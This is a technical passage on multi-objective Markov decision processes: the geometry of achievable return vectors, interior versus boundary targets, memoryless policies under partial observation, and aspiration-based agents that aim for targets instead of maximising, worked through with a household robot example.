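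Such a set of states always exists for a single decision between two actions, by Lyapunov's convexity theorem. A vector measure assigns a vector to each set of states, such as the plant care and water use that result from watering in exactly those states. The theorem implies that these vectors form a closed convex set if the measure is finite and atomless.

This set need not be a polytope. A robot that waters with total probability m uses at least m²/2 litres on average, if it waters only the wettest soil, and at most m − m²/2, if it waters only the driest. The achievable pairs of watering probability and average water use fill the region between these two parabolas, so every boundary point is an extreme point.

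With several steps, the problem is harder because changing the action in some states also changes which states the agent visits later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that a continuous path connects the occupancy measures of any two deterministic policies, and that every point on the path is also the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. With one reward, the returns of deterministic policies therefore form an interval. The proof extends this result to more rewards by induction.

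If some states have positive probability, the agent may have to randomise. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, for every achievable return vector, some chattering policy that uses at most d + 1 deterministic policies reaches it. Their result covers *uniformly absorbing* models, where the expected number of steps remaining after step m goes to 0 as m grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. All discounted models are uniformly absorbing.

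The proof shows that each corner of a target's fibre comes from such a policy. In an atomless model, the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies that meet the target. This gives a new proof of Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem for more general state spaces.

In their later paper on start mixtures, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also characterise the smallest number of deterministic policies needed to achieve a given return vector. In the docking robot example, no start mixture of deterministic policies achieves some of the target vectors. This doesn't contradict their bound of d + 1 policies, because the bound assumes an absorbing model and the robot's model isn't absorbing.

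The set of achievable expected returns can also fail to be closed when there are infinitely many actions. If an agent chooses once among actions n = 1, 2, 3, … and action n earns 1 − 1/n, it can achieve any expected return from 0 up to but not including 1. Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that the set of returns is closed when the set of actions is finite.

### Partial observation

All the policies so far could depend on the exact state. In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent sees only an observation, which may be the same in several states. A *memoryless* policy picks each action at random with probabilities that depend only on the current observation, so the agent can't choose between policies at random at the start and remember which one it chose. The set of returns that memoryless policies achieve may therefore not be convex.

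Suppose the robot can't tell the kitchen from the garden. It always starts in the kitchen, can't tend herbs, and has a discount factor of 1/2 again. At each step it either works, which means cooking or watering depending on where it is, or walks to the other place. A memoryless policy has a single parameter, the probability p of working. Solving the flow equations gives (4 − 2p)/(3 − 2p) discounted visits to the kitchen and (2 − 2p)/(3 − 2p) to the garden, so the return vector is

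( 4p(2 − p)/(3 − 2p), 4p(1 − p)/(3 − 2p) )

As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along a curve from (0, 0) through (1.5, 0.5) to (4, 0). The midpoint of the two ends, (2, 0), is not on the curve, because plant care is zero only for p = 0 and p = 1. A robot that could remember one coin toss would reach (2, 0) by using the toss to choose between always working and always walking.

Even with a single reward, the best memoryless policy may have to randomise. If the owner values only plant care, both deterministic memoryless policies earn 0, and the best memoryless policy has p ≈ 0.63 and earns about 0.54. A robot with memory can earn 2 by walking once and then always working.

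The flow equations still hold, but the robot must also work with the same probability in both places. In terms of the occupancies for cooking, going out, watering and going back, this means c/(c + o) = w/(w + b), which simplifies to cb = wo. This equation is quadratic, so the set of occupancy measures is curved. Müller and Montúfar show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that memoryless policies lead to polynomial constraints of this kind in general. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) finds the best memoryless policy by maximising a linear function under these constraints, instead of solving a linear program. The return equations in the test for a target are still linear, but the solver now has to find a point on a curved set.

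## Where a non-maximizing target can lie, and what its position implies

With finitely many states, discounting and full observation, the robot's owner can name any pair of expected totals and look up its place relative to the pentagon of achievable return vectors. The pair lies outside the pentagon, at a corner, on an edge between two corners, or in the interior. (With three or more metrics, the boundary also has faces of higher dimension, which behave like edges here.)

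| Target | Position | Occupancy measures with this return vector |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | outside | none |
| (2, 2) | corner | one, that of (cook, water) |
| (2.5, 1) | edge | one, halfway between those of (cook, back) and (cook, water) |
| (1, 1) | interior | infinitely many |

A robot whose return vector is on a corner or an edge maximises some weighted sum of the two metrics, whether or not its owner intended it to. The weights can be negative, so the boundary includes points that minimise the metrics as well as points that maximise them. For example, (0, 0) is a corner because it is the best return vector when both metrics have weight −1. Only the policy (out, back) reaches it, so an owner who asks for no food and no plant care gets a robot that walks back and forth forever.

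### Why no weighted sum selects an interior target

For a target z in the interior, the argument has four steps:

1. A small ball around z fits inside the return polytope.
2. Take any weights w that are not all zero. For a small enough ε > 0, the point z + εw is in the ball, and its weighted return is w·z + ε|w|², which is higher than w·z.
3. Every point of the return polytope is the return vector of some policy.
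4. So whatever the weights, some policy has a higher weighted return than the policies that meet the target.

Step 1 can fail when the polytope is flat. For example, suppose the agent is always in either the kitchen or the garden, and the two metrics are the discounted time spent in each. All policies then tie under equal weights, so every target is optimal for those weights. For a target in the relative interior of a flat polytope, the conclusion still holds for all weights under which some policies differ.

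The argument also gives a margin ρ, the distance from z to the nearest side of the polytope. For any weight vector of length 1, some policy's weighted sum exceeds the target's by at least ρ. For (1, 1), ρ is 1. For (1.99, 1.99), it is about 0.013. That target is also in the interior, so it maximises no weighted sum, but a robot that meets it spends at least 98% of its discounted time cooking and watering, much like a robot that maximises food plus plant care. An owner who wants to stay away from maximisation therefore needs to consider the margin as well as whether the target is in the interior.

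### Rewards that the metrics leave out

A robot with an interior target may still be maximising some reward, because step 2 covers only weighted sums of the chosen metrics. As an earlier section showed, (herbs, back) has a return vector in the interior, (1.5, 1.5), but is the only optimal policy if the reward is 1 for tending herbs, 1 for going back and 0 otherwise.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a reward function trivial if all policies have the same expected return under it. A trivial reward need not be constant. For example, if the robot earns 1/2 for cooking or tending herbs, 1 for going out, 0 for watering and −1/2 for going back, every policy has an expected return of 1/2.

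A policy is optimal only for trivial rewards exactly when its occupancy measure lies in the relative interior of the occupancy polytope. Each face of the polytope is the set of optimal measures for some reward, and a measure in the relative interior lies on no face except the whole polytope. If every state can be a start state, the relative interior consists of the measures without zero entries, which belong to policies that take every available action in every state with positive probability. A policy that never takes an available action in some state then has a measure on a smaller face, so it is optimal for a non-trivial reward.

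For every interior target z, some policy has return vector z and an occupancy measure with no zero entries. To find such a measure, let m be any occupancy measure with no zero entries, and let v be its return vector. If v equals z, m is already such a measure. Otherwise, extend the segment from v to z slightly beyond z, to a point z′ that is still in the return polytope. Then z is a weighted average of v and z′, with positive weight on v. The same weighted average of m and any occupancy measure for z′ has return vector z and no zero entries.

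If the return polytope isn't flat, every policy that meets a boundary target is optimal for some non-trivial weighted sum of the rewards. An interior target can be met without optimising any non-trivial reward, but whether the robot does this depends on which policy it uses.

### Counting the freedom

For an interior target, the fibre (the set of occupancy measures that meet the target) contains a measure without zero entries. Small moves from there can't make an entry negative, so only the equations restrict them. The flow equations leave Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1) dimensions, and each metric removes one more, provided that no weighted sum of the metrics, apart from the one with all weights zero, is a trivial reward. The fibre of an interior target therefore has dimension

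Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1) − d

For the robot this is 3 − 2 = 1. With 20 states, two actions in each and two metrics, it is 18.

The fibre of (1, 1) is a line segment. With the entries in the order cook, herbs, out, water, back, it consists of the measures

( (1 − t)/2, t, 1/2 − t/6, (1 − t)/2, 1/2 + t/6 ) for t from 0 to 1

where t is the discounted number of steps spent on herbs. The two ends belong to policies from the section on mixing: the robot with a fair coin in each place at t = 0, and the one that tends herbs with probability 3/4 at t = 1. In between, the robot takes all five actions, so only trivial rewards make its policy optimal.

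The fibre of a boundary target lies in the face of the occupancy polytope that the reward matrix R maps onto the target's own face. The fibre's dimension is the dimension of the polytope's face minus that of the target's face. A corner is usually the image of a single vertex, so its fibre has dimension 0 − 0 = 0. Each side of the pentagon is the image of one edge, so a target between the side's ends has a fibre of dimension 1 − 1 = 0.

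A corner can leave much more freedom if the reward function contains many zeros. Suppose the only metric is the discounted number of waterings, which ranges from 0 to 1.5. Only (out, water) reaches 1.5, but every policy that never waters has a total of 0. The occupancy measures of the policies that never water form a triangle, which has dimension 2, the same as the set of measures that meet an interior target such as 0.5. Forbidding one action is formally a minimisation, but it still leaves the robot plenty of choice.

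The fibre shrinks gradually as the target approaches the boundary, although its dimension drops abruptly there. For the target (1.5, 1.5), the robot can spend anywhere from 0 to 1.5 discounted steps on herbs. For (1.9, 1.9), the range is 0 to 0.3, and for (2, 2), the robot can spend no steps on herbs.

### Choosing within a fibre

An owner can use this freedom to apply a second criterion, such as caution. The simplest such criterion is another linear function of the occupancy measure. If the owner doesn't trust the hose, the robot can minimise watering subject to meeting the target (1, 1), which gives t = 1 and no watering.

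Some criteria can't help choose between points in the fibre because they have the same value at all of them. Every step except walking earns 2 units of food and plant care combined, so a robot with the return vector (1, 1) always spends exactly 1 discounted step walking. An owner who wants less walking would have to change the target.

Optimising a linear criterion that varies across the fibre moves the robot to the fibre's boundary, where at least one entry is zero. The resulting policy is again optimal for a non-trivial reward. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising even a safety criterion, because optimisation can have unintended consequences. They suggest computing a penalty for each candidate action and choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × penalty), where a larger β favours low penalties more strongly.

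One penalty is the disordering potential of a state, which is the highest entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could give the future from that state. If three two-way choices lie ahead and every sequence of choices leads to a different future, the most disordering policy makes all 8 futures equally likely, so the potential is log 8. An agent that prefers low values avoids states from which an internal fault could make the world very unpredictable. Another penalty measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

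The owner can also ask for visits that are spread as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) treats finding a policy of maximum entropy as a convex optimisation problem over the occupancy polytope, and adding the target equations keeps it convex. For (1, 1), the entropy of the five entries is highest at about t = 0.325, where the measure is roughly (0.337, 0.325, 0.446, 0.337, 0.554). For an interior target, the maximizing measure has no zero entries, because the entropy rises infinitely steeply as an entry leaves zero. The resulting policy is therefore optimal only for trivial rewards.

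It is less clear that randomness makes an agent safer. Dima and colleagues argue that an action drawn at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible if harmful actions are rare among those compatible with the target. If they are common, an agent that randomises will probably take one sooner or later, and a criterion that identifies them is more useful than randomising.

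### Thresholds that force or permit maximisation

Suppose the owner asks for at least 2 units of each metric. The robot can get 3 units of either one, but food and plant care sum to at most 4. The target set therefore meets the pentagon only at (2, 2), and the only policy that meets the target is (cook, water), which maximises the sum. In general, if a convex target set touches the return polytope but contains none of the polytope's interior points, some hyperplane separates the two sets, and every policy that meets the target maximises the corresponding weighted sum.

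Lowering both thresholds to 1.9 gives the robot a small range of choices. The achievable part of the target set then has an area of 0.0175, about 0.3% of the pentagon's area.

Lower thresholds have the opposite problem. "At least 1 of each" includes many interior points, but it also includes (2, 2), so the robot may still maximise the sum. The owner also needs upper limits to rule this out. If both totals must be between 1 and 1.5, every acceptable return vector is at least 0.67 away from the boundary of the pentagon.

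With a single metric, a threshold makes the agent what economists call a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough, including the maximum. Dima and colleagues show that their algorithm can turn such an agent into one that avoids the maximum later in the run. Suppose an agent has to collect at least 2 units in expectation, and its action leads with equal probability to a rich place, where it can collect between 0 and 8 units, or to an empty one. Before the move, its expected total ranges from 0 to 4, so its target interval is 2 to 4. The midpoint, 3, is three quarters of the way up the range. In the rich place, the algorithm therefore centres the interval on 6, the same fraction of the new range, and keeps the width of 2. The agent now aims for an expected total between 5 and 7, so it no longer accepts the maximum of 8.

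### Restating a target as a distance

One objection is that an agent with a target is still a maximiser, because meeting the target z is the same as maximising −|Rμ − z|, the negative distance between the return vector and the target.

Aiming for a target return vector can be described as minimizing the distance to it, but no reward function has the negative of that distance as its expected total. Suppose the target is (1, 1), and a start mixture picks (out, back) or (cook, water) with probability 1/2 each at the start and then follows that policy throughout. The mixture's return vector is (1, 1), so its distance to the target is 0, while each of the two policies is √2 away. Under any reward function, a start mixture's expected return is the average of its policies' expected returns, so the mixture can't be better than both.

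Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study what reward functions can express when the reward depends only on the current step. In one version, a user lists the acceptable deterministic policies, and the reward must make exactly those policies optimal. No such reward exists in their example with two states and two actions in each, where the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes the other two policies optimal.

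If the robot's owner accepts only (cook, back) and (out, water), then for both policies to be optimal, both kitchen actions and both garden actions have to be optimal. That makes (cook, water) and (out, back) optimal too. The smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains the two acceptable policies therefore also contains the other two.

Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had a suitable reward fell as the policies in them became less alike. A linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a given set has a suitable reward. It compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

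These results concern deterministic policies, whereas Skalse and Abate consider all stationary policies and require the reward to rank them in the same order as the user's objective. They prove that if any single reward does this for an objective based on several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For instance, no single reward can rank policies by how many thresholds they reach if one policy reaches a threshold that another misses.

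*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, including the distance to a convex set. It shows that for some of these objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal measures. The proof relies on every reward having a deterministic optimal policy, while an objective such as entropy may have none. This reasoning covers the target (1, 1), which no deterministic policy meets, but not (1.5, 1.5), which the policy (herbs, back) meets. An argument using the polytope's faces covers both targets. The fibre of an interior target contains a measure with no zero entries, so any reward that makes the whole fibre optimal makes every policy optimal.

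As their title suggests, Zahavy and colleagues also show that an agent can solve such problems with ordinary reward maximisation if the reward changes between rounds. In each round, one algorithm sets the reward and another finds an optimal policy for it. The average of the resulting occupancy measures approaches the optimum, and with suitable algorithms the error after K rounds is at most of the order of 1/√K. For half the squared distance to a target, one version of the method uses the difference between the target and the average return vector so far as the weights on the metrics. With the target (1, 1), it can go as follows:

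| Round | Weights | Policy | Average return vector so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arbitrary | (cook, back) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (out, water) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (out, back) | (1, 1) |

After three rounds the weights are zero and the average is on target.

The objection holds only if pursuing any goal counts as maximising a function. An agent that wants exactly 1 unit of food is a maximiser in that sense, but it gains nothing from a second unit. People who worry about maximisers usually mean agents that always want more of something, or always want less. The example still gives them some reason for concern, because each of the three policies it mixes is at a corner of the pentagon.

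### Expected totals and single runs

A more serious objection is that an agent can meet an interior target by extreme behaviour. An equal-probability start mixture of (cook, back) and (out, water) has the return vector (1.5, 1.5), as does (herbs, back), and their occupancy measures are the two ends of the same fibre. A robot following (herbs, back) tends herbs whenever it is in the kitchen. A robot following the mixture gets as much food as possible and neglects the plants completely in half of its runs, and does the reverse in the other half.

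The difference shows in the totals of single runs. With (herbs, back), the robot ends up with (2, 2) if it starts in the kitchen and (1, 1) if it starts in the garden. With the start mixture, it ends up with (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 4), each with probability 1/4. The variance of each metric is 0.25 with (herbs, back) and 2.75 with the start mixture.

The Alignment Forum post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives a more drastic example, in which an agent has to restore the pre-industrial climate and its only metric is global mean temperature. The agent would hit the target exactly in expectation if it randomised with the right odds between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The post also considers an agent that randomises at every step between the most warming and the most cooling action. The total over many steps may then be less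 extreme, but each action is still extreme.

The objection is correct, since a target's position alone doesn't guarantee moderation. If the target is in the interior, the agent isn't maximising a weighted sum of the expected totals. But this doesn't restrict unmeasured quantities or how the totals vary around their expected values.

If the user's satisfaction is a nonlinear function of the totals, it matters whether we apply that function to the average totals or to the totals of each run. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a self-driving taxi with time for three steps before it has to recharge. It can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each, which gives totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). Suppose satisfaction is the geometric mean of the two numbers, so it is 0 if either neighbourhood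 gets no rides. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 2) gives average totals of (1.5, 1), whose geometric mean is about 1.22, compared with 1 for (1, 1). But the satisfaction in every run of the coin toss is 0.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar case, in which one policy earns 1.5 times as much as another on both metrics in expectation but scores 0 in every run. For the robot, the geometric mean of the expected totals is 1.5 at both ends of the fibre. The average of the geometric means from single runs is 1.5 for (herbs, back) and 0 for the start mixture.

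### Controlling what happens in a run

When only long-run averages matter, an agent in a weakly communicating model doesn't need to pick a policy at random before each run, because it can reach the target frequencies within a single run. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that the probability of the frequencies still being more than ε from the target after t steps falls exponentially in ε²t, and they note that vectors of average rewards converge in the same way.

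Heavy discounting prevents this kind of averaging. With γ = 1/2, the robot's first step has half of the total weight and the first three steps have 7/8, so later steps can't make up for a one-sided start. With γ close to 1, the robot has much more time to balance its totals.

Even then, the run can consist of long extreme spells. The previous section's robot, which alternates between ever longer stretches of cooking and watering, gets the right averages in every run, but the plants may die during a long stretch of cooking. For the climate, the equivalent would be alternating ice ages and hot periods.

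Mertens and colleagues argue that several timescales can matter within the same problem. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and harm rises steeply at around 25 units a day and at around 400 units a month. The most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to about 17.5 units a day and the other two to about 28 and 56. If the most skilled worker always does this task, everyone's daily dose stays below 25, but that worker's total over 30 days is about 525, which is above the monthly level of 400. If the other two take turns, each exceeds 25 units on the days they do it. A schedule chosen to limit harm on only one timescale can therefore be harmful on another.

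Some of these concerns fit into the occupancy framework as additional metrics. A user who cares about individual steps can count the steps on which some quantity leaves its safe range. This count is a sum of rewards even if the definition of "safe" is nonlinear, so the user can include a limit on its expected value in the target set.

Limits on the totals of a run are harder to handle because the occupancy measure does not determine the variance of a total. For example, the start mixture of (cook, back) and (out, water) gives each metric a variance of 2.75, but the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure gives 2.25. Dima and colleagues compute the variance with a separate recursion, similar to Bellman's equation, for the expected square of the total.

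Another solution is to include the totals in the state. Peng and colleagues show that to maximise expected satisfaction over a fixed number of steps, the agent needs to know only its current state, the rewards it has collected so far and the number of steps left. Suppose satisfaction is the product of two totals, and the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing yet, (1, 1) is better, with a product of 1 instead of 0. If it already has (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11. Peng and colleagues round the collected rewards down to a grid to keep the number of states finite. For smooth satisfaction functions and a fixed number of metrics, this gives an approximation guarantee with a running time that is not exponential in the number of states.

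In such an enlarged MDP, whether a run's totals end up within given limits depends only on the final state. The user can then define a metric that is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is the probability that the totals end up within the limits. Dima and colleagues describe target sets of this kind, which require desirable events to have probability at least α, where α < 1, and undesirable ones to have probability at most β, where β > 0. The robot's owner could ask for expected totals of (1.5, 1.5) and a 90% chance that neither total is below 1. The policy (herbs, back) meets both conditions, but the start mixture of (cook, back) and (out, water) fails the second because at least one total is below 1 in every run.
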